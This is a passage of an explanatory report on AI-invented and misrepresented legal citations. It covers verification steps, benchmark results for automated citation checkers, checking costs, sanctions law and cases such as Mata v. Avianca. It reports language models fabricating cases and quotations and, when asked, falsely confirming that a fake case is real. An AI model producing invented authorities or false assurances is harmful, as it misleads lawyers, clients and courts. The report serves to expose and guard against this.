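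The opposing view is that language models cause otherwise careful people to fail in a new way. Liu and colleagues describe invented citations before AI as rare, and their example is from 2009. A lawyer could once take a neatly formatted citation as a sign that somebody had found the case, because few people would make up a volume and page number. Even good lawyers under pressure could therefore skip the final check fairly safely. With a language model, skipping it can put a fake case in front of a judge. The experiments also show that training, experience and money do not reliably stop people from accepting wrong advice.

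For wholly invented cases, the evidence fits old habits better than automation bias, because a lawyer who looked up the decision would find that it doesn't exist. The tool still made those habits far more dangerous. The evidence on misrepresented cases favours the view that the tool can mislead careful people. A lawyer can read part of a real decision with the tool's summary in mind and come away with the wrong holding, much as the physicians did with their sources. As retrieval makes invented cases rarer, misrepresented ones should make up a growing share of the errors.

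Researchers could help settle how much of the problem is habit by comparing the sanctioned lawyers' briefs from before ChatGPT with those of similar lawyers who have never been sanctioned. Liu and colleagues have already run their checking program on briefs from that period. If the sanctioned lawyers' old briefs contain many more wrong page numbers, misquotations and misread cases, they were probably careless before they used the tool. If the two sets look alike, the tool accounts for more of the problem.

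## Checking citations before a brief is filed

A lawyer needs no technical skill to check a draft that a language model wrote. The lawyer looks up each case in a database separate from the tool, opens the decision and reads it. Reading takes most of the time, but a lawyer who skips it will miss real authorities cited for something they do not support. When Demir consulted Charlotin's database in the autumn of 2026, 933 of its 2,203 court matters involved this error.

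### The steps in order

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss | Where to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every citation and the claim it supports | Nothing yet | Everything | On paper or in a spreadsheet |
| Look up each citation | Non-existent cases | Any error about a real case | CourtListener (free), Westlaw or Lexis (paid) |
| Match the name to the reference | Mismatched names | Wrong pages, quotations and holdings | The same databases |
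| Open the decision | Wrong court or year | Wrong pages, quotations and holdings | The same databases |
| Find the quotation on the cited page | Altered quotations and wrong pincites | Accurate quotations used misleadingly | Often a paid database, because free copies may lack page numbers |
| Read enough to confirm the point | Misrepresented holdings | Later changes in the law | Any full copy of the decision |
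| Run a citator | Decisions that later courts have overturned or weakened | Errors in how the brief quotes or describes the case | KeyCite on Westlaw or Shepard's on Lexis (both paid) |

The list should have a separate line for each time a case appears, because a brief may cite a case correctly on one page and misquote it on another. It should also include short forms such as "Id. at 809", where "Id." refers to the citation just before it. One of the old appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues examined had the wrong page in this kind of citation.

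The non-profit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, which has a free citation search. The search is easy to misuse because a user who pastes in a whole paragraph gets a result only for the first citation in it (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A version for software developers checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million citations.

If CourtListener finds nothing, the case may still be real. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854, about one in ten. Most of these were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Suppose that 1.23% of a model's citations are fake, the rate for early GPT-4o, and that the lookup never finds a match for a fake. In a thousand citations, the lookup would find no match for about 12 fakes and about 100 real cases. The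 lawyer should try a paid database, or search for the parties' names, before deciding that a case is fake. But if the lawyer can't find the decision anywhere, they can't read it and so shouldn't cite it.

A match confirms only that some case begins on that page, not necessarily the case named. In the Princeton drafting experiment (see Section 3), ChatGPT cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, which is where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* begins. Sometimes a mismatch is an innocent mistake. A lawyer in one of the older briefs cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659 when the case is at 276 F.3d 659, and a search by name would have found the right volume.

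With the decision open, the lawyer should check whose view the cited passage states, since it may come from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument it goes on to reject. The lawyer should then compare the quotation with the opinion word by word. In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a federal case in New York, the lead lawyer had looked up the cases on Lexis and confirmed that they were real and relevant. But nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions, according to the lawyers' explanation to the court. *Reminder* (2025), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces that explanation.

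A lawyer can also quote a source accurately and still repeat its mistake. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit swapped the error rates of two of the three research products that Magesh and colleagues tested, giving Westlaw's tool the 17% that belonged to Lexis. The highest local court in Washington, D.C., then copied the swapped figures, as ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.’s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations* points out. A lawyer who quoted either opinion word for word would be wrong about both products. Checking the figures against the original study would catch the error.

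To check a citation, a lawyer needs to read at least the discussion around the cited page, the facts that the rule depended on, and the outcome. The brief in *Fletcher* said one court had reversed a penalty when it had affirmed it, an error that anyone who read the outcome would have caught. The lawyer can test a citation by writing down the sentence in the decision that supports the brief's claim. If there isn't one, the lawyer has to remove the citation or change the claim.

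A citator helps find real cases that the brief describes correctly but that are no longer good law. A case with a citator warning may still be usable, because the later court may have disturbed a different part of the decision. One brief in the Princeton collection cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a 2004 decision unrelated to the Experian case, and notes that the court vacated the judgment on other grounds. Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it against examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare. Until it is ready, a thorough check generally requires a paid subscription.

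A brief can pass every step and still be bad. Hicks cites research by Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case can catch these mistakes, because a citation check doesn't cover them.

### Why asking the chatbot is no check

One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT answered yes. A model without search produces that answer the same way it produces a citation, by predicting likely words. Training that led it to invent a case will probably also lead it to confirm that the case is real.

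In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, the Delaware judge Will (2025) dealt with a motion containing several incorrect citations. She could not find one of its quotations on Westlaw, but ChatGPT attributed it to a decision.

A model can catch some citation errors, but far too unreliably to depend on. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 excerpts from briefs without letting it search, it found 58.2% of the errors, and only 36.9% of its flags were correct. The researchers had planted most of those errors, and a model would probably do worse on citations it invented itself, since whatever led it to write them could also lead it to accept them.

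An assistant connected to a case database can retrieve the actual decision. Free Law Project, for example, offers a connector that lets several popular assistants search CourtListener. The lawyer still has to follow the link and read the case, since the assistant may not have run the search or may have misread what it found. In a Michigan malpractice case, a lawyer who had cited non-existent cases filed an AI-assisted "Notice of Correction". According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, the appeals court found that the notice repeated "the same kind of verification failure".

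### How well automatic checkers work

Software that does the whole check would save a lot of time. To find out how close such software is to working, Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a test set of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors of all five kinds in half of them. The other 300 are the model-written holdings they had checked by hand (see Section 3).

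They then ran five models as agents. An agent takes an action, such as looking up a citation or searching the text of a decision, and uses the result to choose the next one. Each agent had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers scored them on 390 excerpts set aside for testing.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, found 84.4% of the errors. This share is its recall. Its F1 score was much lower, at 55.0%, because F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of alarms that are real errors:

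$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is low whenever either number is low, so a checker can't earn a good score by flagging everything. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.550} \approx 0.41$$

The paper reports 40.8%, which agrees. Of every 100 alarms, about 59 were false.

Liu and colleagues also tested a newer combination, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the Opus 4.8 model. It raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

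| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincites found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Alarms that were real (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |

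The 3.6% is probably not a misprint, because it roughly fits Claude Code's overall recall, which would be several points higher if it had found half of the wrong pincites. GPT-5 was also weakest on pincites. The percentages imply that it missed 49 of 314 errors, including 25 wrong pincites. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on pincites mainly to access, since about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

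Gaps in the free database also caused false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, flagged about two-thirds.

False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in an ordinary brief than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of all citations contained an error. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, one of them bad, and GPT-5 wrongly flags correct citations as often as it did in the benchmark. It would raise seven or eight false alarms and probably catch the one error. Claude Code would raise about one false alarm but would be less likely to catch the error.

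In other respects the test may have been too easy. The researchers made up cases using reporters that don't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". The fake citations ChatGPT produces usually name real reporters, so the 100% score is weak evidence about the fakes that lawyers encounter. The excerpts are also short, with a median of two citations, but GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps on each. It hit the 30-step limit on nearly 30% of excerpts, which caused more than a third of its misses. At the same pace, a brief with 20 citations would take about 150 steps, and Liu and colleagues expect reliability to fall in long documents.

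The usefulness of such a checker depends on how the lawyer uses it. A lawyer who reads only the flagged citations is relying on it to find every error. If a draft contains three errors and the checker has an 84.4% chance of catching each, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through. If the lawyer instead reads every case before running the checker, and misses one error in ten, only about 1.6% of errors will get past both, assuming the checker's misses are unrelated to the lawyer's. The real figure is probably higher, because subtle misstatements are hard for both to catch.

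A cheaper approach is to have two different models judge each citation and send disagreements to a person. Demir tried this with the missing-holding test (see Section 3). Accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a "decision model" chose the same option halved the number of wrong citations. In the version of the test where the right holding was always present, a decision model from Perplexity matched Gemini's accuracy at 1/55 of the cost. But the models saw only the passage that cites a case, not the case itself. The method could therefore help a lawyer decide which citations to read first, but it couldn't confirm that any of them is right.

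Companies also sell citation checkers, including Clearbrief and CiteCheck AI. Neither is in the Princeton benchmark. According to ComplexDiscovery, Clearbrief's founder told a newspaper that a model can change single numbers in a citation, which people find very hard to spot. This is a good reason to have software compare numbers and quotations, since it doesn't get tired as a person does. But the claim is little evidence of how well any particular product works. A firm could test one by planting known errors in an old brief, as Liu and colleagues did.

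### What checking costs

How long does the full procedure take? Consider a brief that cites 20 different cases, half of them with a quotation. Assume that listing the citations takes 10 minutes in total. Each lookup, including matching the name, takes two minutes, each quotation four, each citator search two, and reading each decision 15. These times are guesses, but they are easy to replace with a firm's own. The total in minutes is

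$$10 + (20 \times 2) + (10 \times 4) + (20 \times 15) + (20 \times 2) = 430$$

The full check takes seven hours and ten minutes, including five hours of reading. Some lawyers understandably stop after the lookups, which lets them finish in 50 minutes. If the cases are short or familiar and take five minutes each to read, the total falls to just under four hours. At 30 minutes each, it rises to just over 12 hours.

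Checking on this scale might cancel the time the model saved, for example if a lawyer needs a full working day to check a brief that the model drafted in minutes.

A careful lawyer has to read the cases with or without AI, so the reading shouldn't be counted as extra work that AI creates. Suppose that without a model, the lawyer spends six hours finding cases, five reading them, six writing and a little over two on the other checks, or about 19 hours in total. With a model, finding cases and writing take four hours, one for prompting and three for rewriting and replacing bad citations. The reading and checking take as long as before, so the total is about 11 hours. The lawyer saves eight hours without skipping any of the reading or checks.

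The argument is much stronger when the lawyer already knows the law. A lawyer who has read all the relevant cases for an earlier brief needs only six hours to write the new one and two to check it. If a model drafts it with 20 unfamiliar cases, the job takes 11 hours instead of eight, because the lawyer has five hours of new reading. If the lawyer tells the model to use only the cases from the earlier brief, the job takes about six hours. The saving therefore depends more on how many unfamiliar cases the model brings in than on how fast it writes, and each of those cases adds about 21 minutes on the assumptions above.

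Newer versions of ChatGPT cite more cases per document by default (see Section 3), so lawyers have more citations to check even if the error rate falls. They can limit the checking by asking for fewer citations. Software that links to the supporting page also helps. In the default-judgment experiment (see Section 4), students with an AI assistant worked faster and more accurately when they could open that page with one click.

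In the trial described in Section 3, AI raised students' productivity by 50% to 130% on most tasks, which is some evidence that AI saves lawyers time even after they check the citations. But the students weren't filing anything in court and may not have read every authority in full. If they didn't, the trial overstates how much time AI will save a lawyer who does.

The cost of searching legal records is another obstacle, especially for people without a lawyer. Liu and colleagues cite a law library's estimate that commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 per query, while the federal courts' own records system charges by the page. In Canada, the free non-profit database CanLII covers every jurisdiction, so an Ontario tribunal could fairly say that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search on CanLII". An American court can't assume that a self-represented litigant has anything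 comparable.

### Who has to check

In a firm, the person who checks a brief's citations is often not the person who signs it. The American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules require partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and staff follow the professional rules. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, applies the existing rules to generative AI. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, the ABA's position is that lawyers must understand what these tools can and can't do and independently verify their output before relying on it. The New York association adds that lawyers can't delegate their duties of competence, supervision and candor.

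Not everyone whose name is on a brief has to repeat the whole procedure. In September 2026, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals dealt with a brief for Deutsche Bank that cited four non-existent cases. The lawyer who drafted it, who was handling her first appeal, found the cases with Google's AI search and didn't check any of them. The brief also listed two of her colleagues, and the firm didn't tell the court what either had reviewed. The judges wrote that every lawyer in the firm who signed "bears some responsibility".

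One of them, Stephen Glickman, added that he did not read this as requiring each signer to check every citation. In his view, the main drafter should do that, or each associate should check the section they wrote. A trained paralegal can do a second pass cheaply, he wrote, but third and fourth checks by other lawyers would waste money. He noted that government briefs list senior officials who could not check every citation filed under their names. Supervisors may still be accountable if they have neglected training and oversight.

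Glickman's approach is sensible, because the reading is more likely to get done when one person knows it is their job than when four people each assume somebody else did it. But he was writing only for himself. ComplexDiscovery reports that Eugene Volokh, a law professor who found the opinion persuasive, warned that other judges may disagree. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over false citations and disqualified all of them from the case.

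Co-counsel from another firm are in a harder position, especially local counsel, who are licensed where the case is being heard and often file papers that an out-of-state firm has written. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware recently found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities in one brief, but fined only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility anyway. The finding against him suggests that receiving a draft late is not a defense.

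A co-signer who doesn't do the full check should at least ask who did and see the list of citations with the supporting sentence for each. A spot check is a poor substitute because it will usually miss a single fake (see Section 4), though it does better when there are many.

Lawyers can use the same procedure to check the other side's brief. In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, Barago (2026) argues that lawyers can no longer assume that an opponent's cases exist or support the point they are cited for. One example is Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm that told a bankruptcy court in April 2026 that it "maintains comprehensive policies and training requirements" for AI.

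### The lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee

Citation checks can fail even in a firm that has prepared for the problem. In January 2026, a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a Delaware case about the advance payment of legal fees. The brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and had used it to draft and condense arguments. He gave the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without reading the authorities himself.

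The other side pointed out the errors five days later. The next day, the lawyer told the court that he had used AI, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) found that the correction had mostly removed the quotation marks and kept the false law. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the claim that company managers nearly always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and contains no such claim.

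Deleting the quotation marks turned an altered quotation into a misrepresented holding. This made the error harder to catch, because the only step of the check that would reveal it was reading the case. The day after filing the new version, the lawyer wrote to the court again and insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will replied that the parties have nothing to negotiate when citations are false.

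In her order of 1 July, Will held that a lawyer can't meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". This is compatible with Glickman's advice, because he recommended using paralegals for an extra check after the drafter's own. Will ordered the lawyer to explain whether he had read the decisions before filing the correction, who had entered the prompts, and what instructions the paralegal had received. The firm had to produce its AI policies and show how it had told its lawyers about them, because under Delaware's version of Rule 11 a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

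Since July 2025, the firm's policy had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics before the brief was filed. In November 2026, Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and spared the firm, Brinsa reports. She ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself but did not send him to a class on AI ethics, because he had already taken several and led the firm's own training.

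## Responding when a citation turns out to be fabricated

A lawyer who finds an invented case in a filed brief can often limit the damage by telling the judge at once. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* took 71 days from the first warning to admit that ChatGPT had made up their cases. In his June 2023 ruling on their conduct, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted this in March or April.

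### What happened in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked Judge Castel to dismiss it, because the treaty on international flights gives passengers only two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that two-year period.

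Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the brief, but he wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed it. Their firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", but ChatGPT gave him only summaries and excerpts. LoDuca read the draft for style and grammar, didn't open any of the cases, and signed it on 1 March 2023. If either lawyer had insisted on reading the full decisions, they could not have filed the brief.

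The first warning came on 15 March, when Avianca's lawyers filed a five-page reply naming seven decisions they couldn't find. If the plaintiff's lawyers had withdrawn their brief that week, the matter would probably have ended with little consequence. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to get.

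Castel searched too and could not find several of the cases. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. Schwartz understood that the judge had looked for them and failed, and he could have admitted that he had no full copies either. Instead, LoDuca asked for another week, falsely saying he was on vacation. Schwartz was the one away, and Castel found that the lie helped hide who had written the brief.

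On 25 April, LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, apparently without asking any questions about it. He attached copies or excerpts of eight decisions from an unnamed "online database" and said he couldn't locate the ninth, "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines". A quick read should have stopped him, because the supposed decision in "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Another decision cites itself as precedent. Schwartz had already searched for "Varghese" and found nothing, though his testimony leaves unclear whether he did so before the March filing or only before the affidavit.

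The lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions. "Zicherman", which doesn't exist as cited, brings the total to seven, the number Elrod gives. Castel asked to see nine decisions, and *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026), a law review article, gives nine as the total, but Schwartz testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database.

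Castel ordered LoDuca on 4 May to explain why he should not face a penalty. The first admission came on 25 May, when Schwartz wrote, misleadingly, that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research. At the hearing on 8 June, he conceded that it had been his only source for the argument. He also gave two conflicting accounts of the screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real. The first suggested that the answer had fooled him before he filed anything. In the second, he said that he already suspected the case was fake when he asked, and that the answer confirmed ChatGPT was unreliable.

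In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found that both lawyers, LoDuca and Schwartz, had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had sworn to things he knew nothing about and lied about being on vacation. Schwartz had engaged in "conscious avoidance", which means believing that something is very probably true and taking care not to confirm it. The law treats this as knowledge. Neither the lawyers nor their firm had ever written to withdraw the March brief. Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the three of them and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

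### From suspicion to hearing

In *Mata*, the opponent was the first to notice the fabricated citations. The same thing happened in *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama case in which a judge disqualified three lawyers. According to *Reasonable or Overreach*, an article from EDRM, a professional group for electronic evidence, the other side flagged odd citations in its responses and the court then checked them. In a dispute over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, a footnote in the city's brief questioning the other side's citations was enough to prompt the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and neighbouring states, to look further. The judges counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact.

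Court staff can help confirm whether a decision exists. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, which had supposedly decided "Varghese", confirmed to Castel that the opinion was not authentic and that no one named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

Some judges stop at a warning. In *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe*, a California federal court identified three non-existent citations and told the lawyer that any more might lead to sanctions. Judges who go further normally issue an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why a penalty should not follow. In *Kruglyak v Home Depot USA Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia explains that federal judges acting on their own under Rule 11 must issue this order first, so that the lawyer can answer specific accusations. Castel's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) in *Mata* accused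 Schwartz of citing non-existent cases, submitting copies of invented opinions, and using a false notarization on the April affidavit.

The timetable is short. Castel gave LoDuca about three weeks to reply in writing and name any witnesses, gave Avianca another week to respond, and held the hearing six days after that.

Judges now ask detailed questions. *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the fireworks case, describes an order with seven instructions. The two lawyers had to explain why they should not be sanctioned, supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority, and highlight each passage they had quoted. They also had to say who wrote the briefs, whether anyone had ghostwritten them, whether they had used generative AI, and how they had checked the citations. Lawyers would find it hard to bluff through such an order because they cannot download an invented case from Westlaw.

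The lawyers answered none of the court's questions. They argued that the order was void because the court's clerk had signed it, and that it came from a plot to harass them. Judge Bush held that privilege, which protects legal advice and lawyers' drafts, did not excuse them, because explaining how they checked a citation would reveal neither. He added that lawyers must obey a court order even if a higher court later overturns it.

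Lawyers who answer evasively fare little better than those who refuse to answer. The lawyer in *Fletcher* told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the judges asked which ones, she named several databases. The judges searched the case summaries on three of them for her quotations, found none, and concluded that she had been misleading them.

At a hearing, the judge may question the lawyers under oath, as Castel did, and has to assess each lawyer's conduct separately. Castel acknowledged that the role is awkward, quoting an earlier decision that a judge in this position may be "accuser, fact finder and sentencing judge" at once. Combining these roles is a good reason for the judge to show restraint and to write the accusations down in advance. The appeals courts in *Fletcher* and *Whiting* worked from written answers.

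### The powers judges use and the state of mind each requires

Judges have several powers to penalise a lawyer over a fake citation. The main practical difference between them is whether carelessness is enough.

| Power | What it covers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the opponent's motion | Papers filed in a federal trial court | Unreasonable conduct is enough |
| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | The same papers | Unreasonable conduct in most regions; conduct "akin to contempt" in the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits; bad faith in the Second |
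| Inherent authority | Abuse of the court's process | Bad faith, or conduct close to it |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927, a federal statute | A lawyer who "unreasonably and vexatiously" multiplies proceedings | In the Sixth Circuit, whether the lawyer knew or should have known |
| Appellate Rule 38 | Frivolous appeals | No intent needed |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Breaking a court rule, or conduct unbecoming a member of the bar | The rule names none |

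An opponent who wants a Rule 11 penalty has to serve the motion on the other lawyer and wait 21 days, a period called the safe harbour, before filing it with the court. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion. If Avianca had served such a motion with its reply on 15 March, the period would have ended on 5 April, six days before Castel's first order, and Mata's lawyers would have had a formal chance to avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting their filing. The safe harbour doesn't apply when the judge raises the matter, as happens in most federal cases about invented citations.

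The missing safe harbour is one reason courts disagree about what state of mind sanctions require. The Second Circuit adopted its bad-faith test in 2003 in *In re Pennie & Edmonds*, a trademark case in which lawyers had let a client submit a false sworn statement. The majority reasoned that a lawyer who has no chance to withdraw a paper deserves more protection, and that lawyers would otherwise hold back arguments they ought to make. It also relied on the drafting committee's comment that judges would ordinarily act on their own only in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Judge Underhill, dissenting, read the comment as a prediction about when judges would act, not a limit on when they could, and pointed out that the rule's text sets only a standard of reasonableness.

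In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen's lawyer filed a motion that cited three invented cases. Cohen had supplied them, but the lawyer assumed they had been found by another lawyer who was helping Cohen and whose skill he respected. The judge called this at most "extreme carelessness, not intentional bad faith" and held that he therefore could not impose a sanction. *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* warns that decisions like this could revive the "empty-head, pure-heart" excuse, which the drafters of Rule 11 had meant to abolish. It also reports that in the *Iovino* case, where the lawyer had blamed paid research tools, a federal judge in Virginia found *Cohen* instructive and imposed no sanction.

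LoDuca had also trusted a colleague, yet Castel held that signing a brief after making no inquiry at all was bad faith in itself. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Cohen*, but the different outcomes are easier to explain because LoDuca had, among other things, lied to the judge and ignored several warnings. A New York lawyer who confesses quickly may therefore avoid a Rule 11 penalty, at least if the judge raised the problem and the lawyer made some attempt at checking.

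In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed that anyone who signs a federal court paper should expressly certify that its authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Her wording would make the duty clearer, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the circuits, because signers would still certify only what they believed after a reasonable inquiry. The Second Circuit would presumably still look for bad faith.

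Inherent authority is the power that courts have because they are courts. It allows a wider choice of penalties than most written rules, which is why Bush used it in *Whiting*. Appellate Rule 38 let him award the city its legal fees and double its costs, but not fine the lawyers. But to use inherent authority, a judge has to find bad faith or something close to it. In the Sixth Circuit, the judge must find that the case had no merit, that the lawyer knew or should have known this, and that the lawyer had an improper purpose. Bush inferred the purpose from an attempt to win by means that the law did not allow. On that reasoning, many lawyers who rely on invented cases could meet this test, though Bush also pointed to the *Whiting* lawyers' refusal to explain themselves.

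Section 1927 fits these cases less well because it is aimed at lawyers who drag out a case. Castel declined to use it in *Mata* because the fake citations, though harmful in several ways, had not caused delay. The Fifth Circuit also read it narrowly in January 2026, about six weeks before ruling on the fake quotations in *Fletcher*. It vacated a penalty of about $13,000 against another lawyer at the firm, partly because the false claims in that lawsuit had come to light too early to multiply the proceedings. The Sixth Circuit's test for the statute comes from *Bojicic v. DeWine* (2025), an unrelated case summarised by the State Bar of Michigan.

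Appellate Rule 38 is easier to apply because an appeal can be frivolous even if nobody intended it to be. Bush distinguished an appeal that nobody could win from one that a lawyer argues frivolously. *Whiting* was the second kind. He thought some real case law might have supported the appeal, but the lawyers had cited fake cases.

Who gets the money also depends on which power the court uses. Under Rule 11, judges can award the opponent's legal fees if the opponent moved for sanctions. When judges act on their own, the penalty normally goes to the court. If an opponent finds a fake citation and serves a motion, but the other side withdraws the brief within 21 days, the opponent gets nothing under Rule 11 for the hours spent finding it.

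### How to correct the record

A lawyer remains responsible for a brief after filing it. Castel held that leaving a false statement uncorrected in a pending motion amounts to arguing it again, which Rule 11 covers. Elrod wrote that if the lawyer in *Fletcher* had found her errors in the three months before the court did, she should have told the court immediately and asked to file a corrected brief.

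Before writing to the court, the lawyer should look up every other citation in the brief and in any earlier filing prepared the same way. Fabricated citations tend to appear together, and reporting more of them a week later will make the first report look incomplete. The check shouldn't delay the letter for long, so if it will take several days, the lawyer can report the known fabrications now and give a date for the rest.

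The letter to the court should list each false citation, explain how it got there, and name the tool. In May 2026, lawyers for a former Homeland Security official apologised to a federal judge in California for quotations that did not exist. One of them explained that he had drafted the motion with Anthropic's Claude because time was tight (Bloomberg Government, *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, 2026). Deadline pressure is a weak excuse, but the judge didn't have to ask a second time to learn of it. Keeping the prompts also helps. Schwartz filed his ChatGPT history, which let Castel see exactly what he had asked for.

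The lawyer should then withdraw the affected passage and ask permission to file a corrected version. Each replacement case needs the full check. If no real case supports the point, the lawyer must drop it or tell the judge that no precedent supports it. The Delaware lawyer discussed in Section 5 instead removed the quotation marks and kept the false law, editing the brief to look correct without asking whether the argument still held.

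The client needs to know too, because the mistake may weaken the case or lead the client to want a different lawyer. In Mata, the court ordered the lawyers to send their client its decision, the hearing transcript and their false affidavit. A phone call in March would almost certainly have been a better way to tell him.

Finally, the lawyer should offer to pay for the time the other side spent on the fake citations. In Mata v. Avianca, the airline never asked for its fees, and Judge Castel did not award any. But Rule 11 may give the other side nothing if the lawyer withdraws the brief in time, so an offer is sometimes the only way it gets its money back. An offer also leaves less harm for the judge to remedy.

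*Mata* includes an example of a correction that worked. The lawyers hired to defend Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief. They corrected the error promptly without being asked, and Castel dealt with it in a footnote, calling it "an innocent mistake".

### An admission that counted and a warning that didn't

In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, a lawyer in an immigration appeal had cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, admonished the lawyer and imposed no further penalty. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) recounts that at oral argument the lawyer denied using AI. The lawyer then wrote to the court, admitting to having copied the citations from another brief,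 which could not be found, and apologising for not checking them. The admission came only after the judges had asked, but it was voluntary and explained where the citations came from.

The law firm Kegler Brown attributes the lenient result in *Dec* partly to the lawyer's genuine acceptance of responsibility. It also mentions that the fake citations were few, appeared in a section on the standard of review, and did not affect the outcome. Contrition doesn't always help this much. The firm contrasts *Dec* with a Sixth Circuit case in which the judges called the misconduct "inexcusable" whatever the intent, took away the lawyer's fees and removed the lawyer from the case.

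The lawyer in *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure case, also kept citing fake cases after being given a chance to stop. According to Fisher (2026), in *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, the borrower's opening brief on appeal cited six cases that do not exist. The bank pointed this out and asked for sanctions. The borrower's side blamed citation and formatting errors, promised to correct them in the next brief, and opposed sanctions with more fake cases. In the next brief, it conceded "a serious error" but corrected nothing. Two later letters to the court contained more fabrications. When the judges reviewed earlier papers, they found others in a motion that had already won the borrower some relief.

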